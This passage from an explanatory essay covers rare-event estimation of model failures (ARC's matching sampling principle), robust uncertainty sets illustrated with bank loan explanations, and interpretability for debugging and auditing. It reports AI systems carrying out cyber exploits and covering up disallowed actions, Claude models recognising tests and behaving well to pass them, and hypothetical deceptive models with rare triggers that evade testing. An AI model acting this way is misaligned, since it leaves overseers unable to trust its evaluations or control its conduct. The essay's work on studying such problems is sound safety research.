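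The other two methods don't need to find a success. The first, which is simpler, fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The second splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the parts really are independent and contribute equally, an event with a probability of one in a billion should start to appear after about 32,000 real samples.

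Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by $p/q-\ln(p/q)-1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The table shows average scores, using the best constant guess in place of ordinary sampling.

| Model | Constant | Bell curve | Recombined activations | Token-by-token search | Random-walk search |
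|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| Two layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| Four layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The searches did best, which was disappointing for ARC's approach. Recombination improved with many more samples but levelled off at a worse score than the searches', so its assumption of independence must have been the problem. However, searching can't work for every model. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but estimating that output's probability is easy because the outputs are effectively random.

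This score is infinite for an estimate of zero, and many of the estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that real testers wouldn't have those probabilities, and they repeat the comparison with a score that stays finite at zero. The searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

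Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into more common steps. It estimates how often the activations get part of the way towards producing the token, then how often those get further, and multiplies the results. Nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a billion. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. The new method still treats the coordinates of the adjusted activations as independent, and it badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens because the distribution it fitted had the wrong tails.

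All these tests used single output tokens and inputs with independently chosen tokens. A real catastrophe would more likely involve a long series of actions.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted a more precise goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that understanding a model's structure can always do at least as well as sampling it. For every architecture, there should be an estimator $G$ that takes the weights $\theta$, an explanation $\pi$ of their structure and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In about the time it takes to run the model $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, it should achieve

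$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people don't need to be able to read it. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the question in the full version depends on a randomly chosen context, and the answers must be accurate on average over contexts.

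The estimator also has to be *mechanistic*, a term ARC has not formally defined. ARC researcher Mike Winer explained in June 2026 that such an estimator never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. His example is the share of whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Twelve is $2\times2\times3$, so it has three prime factors and doesn't count.

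Suppose someone checks 10,000 random numbers and finds that 5,050 of them have an even number of factors. Sampling gives an estimate of 50.5%. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the share is half and that the results for different numbers are unrelated. The 10,000 results then provide no evidence about the other billion numbers, so the 50 even results beyond the expected 5,000 raise the estimate only from 50% to 50.000005%.

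If the numbers behave like coin flips, the mechanistic estimate is typically off by about 0.0015 percentage points and the sampled one by about 0.5. Mathematicians proved long ago that the share approaches half. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that the imbalance grows little faster than it would for coin flips. But the mechanistic estimate doesn't require a proof. If the true share were 50.5%, the estimate would stay wrong until someone found the reason and added it to the estimator. ARC is betting that such a reason always exists and can be found.

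Structure can help much more with rare events. For example, a detector might flag an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold, and the model's structure might show that these conditions are independent. If each condition holds once in a million inputs, all three hold together once in $10^{18}$. Estimating the three rates separately would take about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$.

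ARC asks only that its methods match sampling in general, because some behaviour has no explanation shorter than checking every case. For example, a circuit might depend on ten of its input bits and happen to output 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases. The only way to learn that figure would be to check them all. ARC expects trained networks to have enough structure for its methods to do much better than sampling, but it hasn't yet shown this.

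### An estimator for random networks

The clearest success so far is for multilayer perceptrons with random weights and Gaussian inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimate the average output of a particular network without running any inputs through it. They start with summary statistics of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them.

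For example, suppose the inputs to two neurons are uncorrelated and bell-shaped, each with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so each neuron's output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. If a neuron in the next layer adds the first output and subtracts twice the second, its input has a mean of about −0.40 and a variance of about 1.70. That input isn't exactly bell-shaped, so the full method tracks *cumulants*, a series of statistics that starts with means and covariances and continues with measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes longer.

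Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width, when the number of layers is fixed, the target error is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. In tests on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the method needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it tracked the most cumulants. These figures compare arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the current code spends most of its running time on steps that account for only a small fraction of those operations.

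The method was especially good at rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the network's last activation function with a test of whether a value exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities around 2 in a million with an error below 30%. Sampling with that much computation would be less accurate than always guessing zero.

Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights structure that the method doesn't account for. Perhaps for this reason, when Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, ordinary training was slightly more efficient. ARC hopes to build an explanation of the structure during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. Finding an explanation afterwards may be infeasible, since most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so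 that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure in this way.

### Which samples can be trusted

Analyzing a model's weights cannot show how often people ask for help with homework. That requires looking at real requests, so sampling still seems necessary. Winer answers that a model and its inputs should be treated differently. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the inputs for that purpose unless someone has tampered with the data. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the inputs from samples, but not to assume that the model will keep behaving as it has so far.

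Suppose a model fails whenever some quantity $x$ exceeds 4, and $x$ follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. If the true mean is 0, the failure rate is about 1 in 32,000, so a thousand samples will probably contain no failures. But they are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.03, and an error of that size changes the calculated failure rate by only about 14%. Most of the advantage over counting failures comes from assuming a bell curve, so the estimate could be far too low if extreme values are more common than the curve predicts.

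### Objections from a former colleague

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that the plan can work, partly because some facts have no short explanation. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and there is nothing more in the model to explain. But if an explanation can include that as a brute fact, it might also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, and a deceptive model would pass. Demanding deeper explanations for everything could waste enormous effort on physics the model never learned, since a model may learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning a theory of gravity.

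ARC has since taken the firmer position that everything the model computes needs an explanation and only facts about the data can go unexplained. It also prefers these facts to be simple. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it should not count as a fact about the data. This distinction is clearer than the earlier one, but nobody has tested it on a model trained on real text.

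Matolcsi's next objection is that a trigger can be rarer than any threshold. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors were kept secret when it was published as a challenge. A model could behave well until it sees the factors, which might not happen until computers are powerful enough to find them. A random guess at a number of the right length would have about a $10^{-308}$ chance of being correct. The failure rate would be so small that training against even a perfect estimate of it would have no effect. Hilton suggests describing a distribution by a condition, such as inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, even if nobody can produce such an input. In principle the same could work for "inputs that contain the factors", but testers would have to think of that condition first.

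The most serious problem may be the lack of a worked method for real data. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the failure rate is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. How correlated the properties are depends on the world, so studying the model may not reveal it. ARC replies that its estimates only need to reflect what the model has learned about such correlations. Matolcsi accepts this as a reasonable standard for catching a model that is planning something, but he doesn't see how estimates that meet it could predict ordinary malfunctions, whose frequency the model need not have learned. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data, though he thinks the problem has recently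 become a series of well-defined technical questions.

These objections limit what such estimates can establish, but don't show that they are impossible. An estimate applies only to a named distribution, and unlike with a high-probability bound, the chance that it is wrong is unknown. But it should remain reliable for an unusual model, including one trained to behave well on exactly the inputs that testers are likely to draw. It can also cover some shifts in the distribution. If the failure rate is one in a billion and no input becomes more than 1,000 times as likely, the rate stays at or below one in a million. Supporting the one-in-a-billion figure by sampling would take 3 billion tests without a failure. No useful limit of this kind holds for the year 2032, which goes from almost never appearing in the inputs to appearing in all of them, so testers would have to include it in the distribution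 from the start.

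## Which uncertainty sets can be defended, and what pessimism costs

Whether a claim is a proof or an estimate, someone has to decide which unlikely inputs it must cover. This choice affects how good an explanation looks and can change which of two explanations looks better.

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, and has two explanations of it, A and B, each a list of if-then rules. Salaried employees submit 90% of applications and self-employed people submit the other 10%. A disagrees with the network on 2% of salaried applications and 22% of self-employed ones, which is 4% overall. B disagrees on 5% of each group. The table shows each explanation's highest expected disagreement under several uncertainty sets.

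| What can change | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 5% |
| Any past application can become more or less common, within a limit | 24% | 27% |
| The self-employed share can rise to 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Arbitrary applications can replace 10% of the total | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| Any single application within the bank's rules can be the only one that counts | 100% | 100% |

The limit in the second row is just large enough to allow the change in the third, but A wins in the second row and B in the third.

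### Reweighting past applications

The second row uses a *divergence ball*, which contains reweighted versions of the nominal distribution $P$. A new distribution $Q$ makes input $x$ more common by a factor $r(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$. The ball limits the overall change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[f(r(x))\big]\le\rho,$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(r)=r\ln r$ gives the KL divergence. The table uses $f(r)=(r-1)^2$, the Pearson divergence, with $\rho=1$.

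Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that when each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, the worst-case error over one of these balls depends only on the average error and rises with it until it reaches 100%. They studied classifiers, but the same proof covers explanations that either agree or disagree with a model.

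Let $p$ be the average disagreement. Take any reweighting and replace the factors on the disagreeing inputs with their average, $r_1$, and those on the agreeing inputs with their average, $r_0$. Expected disagreement is still $pr_1$. The divergence can't increase, because a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The worst case is therefore the largest value of $pr_1$ that satisfies

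$$p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0=1,\qquad p\,f(r_1)+(1-p)\,f(r_0)\le\rho.$$

The only fact about the explanation that remains is $p$. It no longer matters which inputs the explanation gets wrong.

The worst case rises with $p$. Suppose the ball lets disagreement grow from $p$ to at most $w$, which is below 100%, and another explanation has a higher average, $p'$. If $p'$ is at least $w$, any increase takes it past $w$. Otherwise $p'=(1-\lambda)p+\lambda w$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The divergence is convex in the starting and final rates together, and it is zero when both are $w$, so the divergence for a move from $p'$ to $w$ is at most $(1-\lambda)\rho$. This is below the limit $\rho$, so disagreement can rise above $w$.

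For the Pearson divergence, the worst case is $p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$, capped at 100%. With $\rho=1$, this gives 24% for A and 27% for B. A larger ball raises both figures but never makes B's lower than A's.

In the earlier example with a thousand inputs, a rival explanation did have a lower error than the original under reweighting. This was possible because the rival had a small, graded error of 0.03 on every input. If it had instead been completely wrong on 30 inputs, its worst-case error under a cap of 20 would have been 60%, compared with 20% for the original. The bank could also use a graded loss, such as the difference between the default risk the model calculates and the risk the explanation predicts.

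Hu and colleagues show that a similar problem affects training, even with the graded losses that classifiers usually train on. In one of their tests, on census records, ordinary training gave an error of 15.3%, which could rise to 30.4% if the proportions of the classes changed. Training against a divergence ball gave 15.4% and 30.4%. On satellite images, training against the ball was worse than ordinary training by both measures, possibly because it gave too much weight to outliers. In the bank's case, a few mistyped incomes could dominate the choice of explanation. *DORO* (2021) changes the objective so that training doesn't overfit to outliers.

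A divergence ball is reasonable if the bank expects future applications to resemble past ones but doesn't know which kinds will become more common. *Robust Validation* (2020) sets the ball's size by dividing existing data in many random directions and choosing a ball large enough to cover the shifts towards most of the resulting subsets. But reweighting past data can't introduce an applicant unlike any in the records, because a probability of zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

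### Changed shares of named groups

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to give every member of a group the same factor. For the Pearson divergence and a moderate $\rho$, the worst case becomes

$$R+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the average error, $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $R_g$ is the error in that group. The second square root measures how unevenly errors are spread across groups. It is 6 percentage points for A and zero for B, so with $\rho=1$ the worst cases are 10% and 5%. In the unrestricted ball, B scored badly because the worst distribution could pick out exactly the applications that B gets wrong, even if they have nothing else in common.

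Training for robustness to group shares tends to raise the ordinary error. On the census records, it cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Hu and colleagues tested eight datasets with changing class shares. The worst case improved on seven of them, and the ordinary error rose on seven.

Hu and colleagues suggest grouping data by time and place of collection, since data from the same time and place may well change together. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, give hospitals, regions and demographic groups as examples of groups. The bank could support its choice of groups by showing that their shares changed in past recessions while the disagreement within each group stayed about the same.

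*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tested what happens when the second half of that evidence, which is easy to overlook, is missing. The test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds are on water, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the background. That classifier was right on 97.3% of images overall but only 62.6% of images in the group where it did worst. Methods that use the group labels raised the worst-group figure to about 90%.

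Jo and colleagues then changed the birds within one group, so that the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training images and all seabirds in the test images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.2% to 79.1% for LISA, which blends training images, and from 90.3% to 84.4% for PDE, which starts with a balanced subset and gradually expands it.

Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, fell by 2.4 points, from 94.1% before the shift with correct labels to 91.7% after it. It seemed to improve because it had scored only 90.6% on the original dataset, which labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. The falls for LISA and PDE may also be understated, since their original scores come from the same mislabelled data.

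The effect was much larger in a second test, where the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and the rare group was blond men. When the training images showed blond men only without glasses and the test images showed them only with glasses, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%.

Jo and colleagues' own method lets group shares change and also lets each group's data move a limited distance, with a larger limit for smaller groups. Its score still fell from 90.4% to 72.1% on the celebrity photographs. These results are for classifiers, but the same risk applies to explanations. If the bank's self-employed applicants used to be shopkeepers and are now delivery drivers, the measured 22% and B's 5% may no longer apply.

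Large networks have a further problem with group-based training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* points out that a network can fit its training data perfectly, so every group's training error is already close to zero and the method has little left to improve. A short list of rules is less likely to have this problem, because it usually can't fit all the data.

### Small movements and generated applications

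A Wasserstein ball allows the inputs themselves to change, so it can include applications that nobody has submitted. Changing the inputs can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A's disagreements lie in 40 narrow income bands, each containing 0.1% of applications, for a total of 4%, while B's lie in one wide band containing 5%. If a small change in income can move another 0.1% of applications into each band from each side, A's worst case is 12% and B's is 5.2%.

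Evidence about measurement error would justify such a set. If the bank compares stated incomes with tax records and finds that they usually differ by less than 3%, it has a reason to allow changes of up to 3%. A single distance that combines euros of income with years of employment would be harder to justify.

A distance also doesn't distinguish possible applications from impossible ones. If a change adds 10 years of employment to a 30-year-old applicant who has worked for 12, and leaves the age alone, the resulting application is impossible. Burger found that noise made most of the altered census records impossible. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, note that practical approximations to Wasserstein balls can contain many invalid distributions and lead to overly cautious decisions. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally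 Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, add that the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball typically puts all its probability on separate points, which is unrealistic for quantities that vary smoothly, such as demand. Their method excludes these distributions, as well as changes that break the known order of cause and effect.

Wen and Yang want an uncertainty set that includes new kinds of input, stays consistent with the nominal distribution and is practical to search. Divergence balls exclude new kinds of input, and Wasserstein balls are hard to search without the approximations just described. Wen and Yang's alternative uses a generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. They adjust the model's parameters to maximize the loss, while requiring the model to still reconstruct the original data well. They prove that this requirement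 limits the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ between the original distribution and the generated one.

However, this limit mainly prevents the generator from neglecting applications that do occur, and does much less to prevent impossible ones. If 90% of the generator's output follows the original distribution and 10% is nonsense absent from the data, the divergence is only $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. The generator may have learned enough about real applications to avoid producing nonsense, but the bank would need to check this separately. For example, the bank could train it on applications from before a past recession and test whether adjusting it can produce realistic versions of those that followed. It may not produce any applications from delivery drivers, for instance, if it never learned about them.

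The fourth row of the table gives the result if the 10% can be anything at all. With a replaced share $\varepsilon$, the worst-case error is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[L(x)]+\varepsilon\sup_x L(x).$$

For simple disagreement, the last term is $\varepsilon$ for any explanation that is ever wrong, so this set can't put B ahead of A either. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst case can be infinite. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, avoid this by using data to find a region that, with a stated level of confidence, contains most of the probability. They allow arbitrary replacements only inside that region and bound the effect of the rest separately.

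### A written operating domain

The bank could also specify which applications the explanation covers, such as complete applications from adult residents for loans between €1,000 and €50,000. It can't control the mix of applicants next year, but it can program its system to refer all other applications to staff. Evidence that the system does this reliably is enough to justify the boundary.

A claim about every application within the boundary is very demanding. Both explanations score 100% in the table because each disagrees with the model on at least one permitted application. A graded loss would at least distinguish a near miss from a serious error. The bank could also combine the written domain with limits on group shares, and claim only that expected disagreement stays low for mixtures within those limits.

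Permitted ranges for individual features can still allow impossible combinations, such as a mortgage held by someone who owns no property. Excluding these combinations can make explanations shorter. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives an example with three yes/no features, in which the first two are both "yes" exactly when the third is. An explanation that fixes the third feature then covers the same cases as one that fixes the first two, so a reader needs only one.

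The opposite mistake is to leave out a condition that matters. For example, a new kind of forged payslip could satisfy every written rule. This is a bigger problem for a language model, because a limit like "questions about medicine" is much harder to define and enforce than a range of loan amounts.

### Maxmin, regret and the price of robustness

People who agree on the set may still disagree about how cautious to be. Minimising the worst expected loss corresponds to *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. Under this rule, a person chooses the option whose lowest expected utility, across all distributions in the set, is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, including a taste for hedging when they don't know the odds, choose as if they follow this rule. But their theorem derives the set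 from the person's preferences, so a bank can't use it to decide which set to adopt. Chen and colleagues describe the same equivalence from the perspective of statistics, where researchers have long represented uncertain beliefs as sets of probability distributions.

Leonard Savage's *minimax regret* rule compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. Regret is the difference between the two, and the rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the bank has another pair of explanations with these rates of disagreement:

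| Explanation | Ordinary year | Recession | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2% | 20% | 2 points |
| Cautious | 12% | 18% | 10 points |

Maxmin selects the cautious explanation because its worst-case disagreement is 18%, compared with 20% for the short one. The regret criterion selects the short explanation, which is only 2 points worse in a recession and 10 points better in an ordinary year. Both explanations do badly in a recession, and maxmin depends only on the small difference between them there. The short explanation also has lower expected disagreement unless the chance of a recession is above 83%.

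But the regret rule's choice between two explanations can depend on a third that it doesn't choose. Suppose someone proposes a third explanation that disagrees on 30% of applications in an ordinary year and 8% in a recession. The short explanation's largest regret rises to 12 points, because it is now 12 points behind the best option in a recession. The cautious one's is still 10, and the new one's is 28. The regret rule therefore switches from the short explanation to the cautious one, while maxmin picks the cautious one with or without the third.

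A better-supported set may remove the conflict. If the bank has good evidence that no more than 30% of its applications will come from regions in recession, the worst cases are 7.4% for the short explanation and 13.8% for the cautious one. Both rules then choose the short one.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced the term *price of robustness* in 2004 for the performance a decision gives up under expected conditions in exchange for protection. In this example, the cautious explanation gives up 10 percentage points in an ordinary year. For the first pair, choosing B over A gives up only 1 point. Bertsimas and Sim reduce this loss by limiting how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values at once, since they are unlikely to all do so together. ROPE's original limit on how many features can change follows similar reasoning.

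### Guarantees that are too long to read

Pessimism can also make an explanation harder to use. A refused loan applicant may want to know which facts led to the decision. A rigorous answer is an *abductive explanation*, a set of features that guarantees the decision, as in the heart-disease example, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) argues that high-risk decisions need this kind of rigour, because explanations from popular methods can be consistent with both approval and refusal. Such an explanation tells the applicant little about why they were refused, since it also describes people who got the loan.

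The price is length. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that guaranteed explanations are often larger than people can easily take in. The usual response is to keep the features fixed at the applicant's values, $v_S$, but let the decision change occasionally:

$$\Pr\big(M(x)=M(v)\mid x_S=v_S\big)\ge\delta.$$

Here $S$ is the set of features in the explanation and $v$ is the applicant. When $\delta=1$ and every combination is possible, this is the full guarantee.

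Izza and colleagues measured how much shorter explanations become when the guarantee is weakened. For a decision tree that detects spam, explanations with a full guarantee used 7.4 features on average, compared with 3.7 for a 95% guarantee and 2.4 for a 90% guarantee. The reduction was much smaller for a tree trained on census records, where the averages were 6.8, 6.2 and 5.6. For a naive Bayes classifier trained on chess positions with 37 features, lowering the guarantee to 98% cut the average from 12.1 features to 5.7.

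However, these percentages assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely. The exceptions to a 95% guarantee could be combinations that never occur, or they could describe half of the real applicants. The bank therefore has to choose a distribution to interpret the guarantee. By accepting exceptions, it gives up the main advantage of a claim about every input.

Izza and colleagues' comparison with Anchor, an established method that searches for short rules by sampling, suggests how much the choice of distribution can matter. On records of skin diseases, Anchor's rules averaged 4.8 features when it sampled from the data's own distribution and 13.1 when it treated all combinations of feature values as equally likely. Over all combinations, the shorter rules held only 33% of the time and the longer ones 87%. The shorter rules may still hold for real patients, who are not spread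 evenly over all combinations.

Exact probabilistic explanations are also usually impractical to compute, according to *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023). The paper's algorithms instead find sets from which no single feature can be removed without breaking the guarantee. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes another approach, *inflated explanations*, which keep the certainty and can broaden a condition from an exact value to a range. "Income below €30,000" covers many more applicants than "income of €24,310" without adding a condition.

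### Fixing the set before the test

A has the lower worst case if the bank limits the self-employed share to 12%, but B does if the limit is 20%. A researcher who has already seen the disagreement rates can therefore decide which explanation wins by choosing the set. Similarly, only someone who knew the results of DIROCA's tests could have picked the best radius. The bank should write down its groups, limits and loss before it compares the explanations.

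Those choices should follow from how the bank will use the explanation. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) similarly builds its set from the kinds of shift researchers expect in the task, instead of using the usual abstract balls. If the bank wants to forecast how many loans the model will approve next year, limits on group shares may be enough. If it wants to tell an individual why the model refused a loan, a low average for that person's group offers little protection, so the claim has to cover individual applications.

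An uncertainty set should be at least large enough to include past failures. Suppose the self-employed share rose to 40% in the last recession and the bank's previous explanation stopped working. A Pearson limit of 0.5 on group shares would allow a rise only to 31%, so it would exclude an event that has already happened. Any set for the name circuit should now include prompts about kisses and necklaces. But past failures can't show that a set is large enough. Someone who had seen only blond men without glasses would have no past failure involving glasses to include.

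Since no single limit is certain to be right, the bank should report results for several:

| Largest self-employed share | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (today) | 4% | 5% |
| 15% | 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 7% | 5% |
| 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 100% | 22% | 5% |

Someone who is confident that the share will stay below 15% can choose A. Anyone less sure can weigh B's loss of 1 percentage point today against its gain of 5 if the last recession repeats itself.

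## What monitoring, auditing and approval require

The bank's choice of uncertainty set depended on what it wanted the explanation for. People who oversee language models likewise need interpretability claims of very different strength depending on whether they are finding the cause of a known fault, searching for hidden problems, monitoring a model in use or deciding whether to release it.

### Debugging a known fault

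Developers debugging a model start from a failure that has already happened, and the explanation only has to fit that failure and perhaps some close variants. Suppose a coding agent deleted files it should have kept in 30 recorded runs, and a researcher blames a phrase in its instructions. The researcher can remove the phrase and repeat the runs. If the deletions stop in 27 of them, the other three need a different explanation. The researcher doesn't need a distribution of inputs or a bound, because the list of cases is complete.

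*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gave such investigations as one reason for a change of direction at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted in a particular episode, or what in its situation drove the decision.

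A good explanation of an incident doesn't guarantee that a repair based on it will work elsewhere. If engineers change the instructions for every user, they are predicting how the agent will behave on new inputs, and they need to test that prediction separately.

### Auditing for a hidden problem

An auditor looks for a problem that nobody has reported, and one confirmed case is enough to show that it exists. Even an unreliable tool can help if the auditor has another way to check its leads. If only 10 of 50 leads are right, the auditor wastes time on the other 40 but still finds 10 real problems.

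*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This figure is rough, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness and may have disturbed other behaviour, but it was enough to show that the original 0% was misleading.

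A later audit, of Claude Opus 4.6, used a tool that describes activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into a text description and another to rebuild the activation from that text. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly require the text to be true or even readable. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers then confirmed them with other methods, including varying the prompts. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with the tool than without it.

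A claim about how common a problem is needs more evidence than a claim that it exists. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports its tests of the model, describes a review of audit transcripts using interpretability tools. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 6 meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

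The true share depends on the judge's error rates. Suppose it gives a high score to 80% of the transcripts that contain the problem and 10% of those that don't. A measured share of 43% then implies a true share of $(0.43-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)$, or 47%. If it gives a high score to 30% of those that don't, the true share is only 26%. Some transcripts contain the problem in either case. cheema mainly complains that the system card offers little or no estimate of how awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour. Rerunning the tests with the awareness suppressed, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, would give a rough estimate.

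### Auditing explanations without access to the model

The auditors in these examples could read the model's activations. Outsiders usually see only its decisions and whatever explanations the provider offers. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders can tell if the explanations are accurate. They imagine a company that screens job applications with a machine-learning model and has a motive to make its explanations look fair.

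Each applicant $x$ receives a *local explanation*, which consists of a simple rule $g_x$ and a region $R_x$ of similar applicants to whom the rule supposedly applies. The rule's error is how often it disagrees with the model in that region:

$$e(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim P}\big[g_x(x')\ne M(x')\mid x'\in R_x\big].$$

The auditor sees a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate the share of explanations with an error of at least $\gamma$. To judge one explanation, the auditor has to see several applicants from its region. If the region contains one applicant in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 will include only about ten.

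Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample has to grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the probability of the smallest region. With much less data, any auditing method will fail at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with a sample of about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2},$$

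ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $\epsilon_1$ is the relative tolerance on the threshold $\gamma$, and $\epsilon_2$ is the tolerance on the estimated share. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_1$ are both 0.1 and $\epsilon_2$ is 0.05, the formula gives about 10 million applicants. If the smallest region contains one applicant in a million, it gives 10 billion.

Regions can be far smaller than that when a model uses many features. In one example, inputs lie on three nested spheres, and the model outputs "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the inputs, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion. They argue that popular explanations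 of image classifiers have the same problem, since you can learn little from the explanation of one photograph about almost any other.

These results apply to an auditor who can't choose the inputs. An auditor who could run the model freely might generate 1,000 realistic applicants inside a single region and measure the rule's error there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore conclude that outside auditors need more access to the model. They add that accurate local rules can still mislead people in other ways, so passing this audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

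A rule that allows no exceptions is easier to disprove than one that allows some. If the company says that everyone with less than two years' experience is rejected, a single accepted applicant with one year's experience refutes it. If the company says that 95% of such applicants are rejected, the auditor has to estimate the rejection rate.

### Monitoring a model in use

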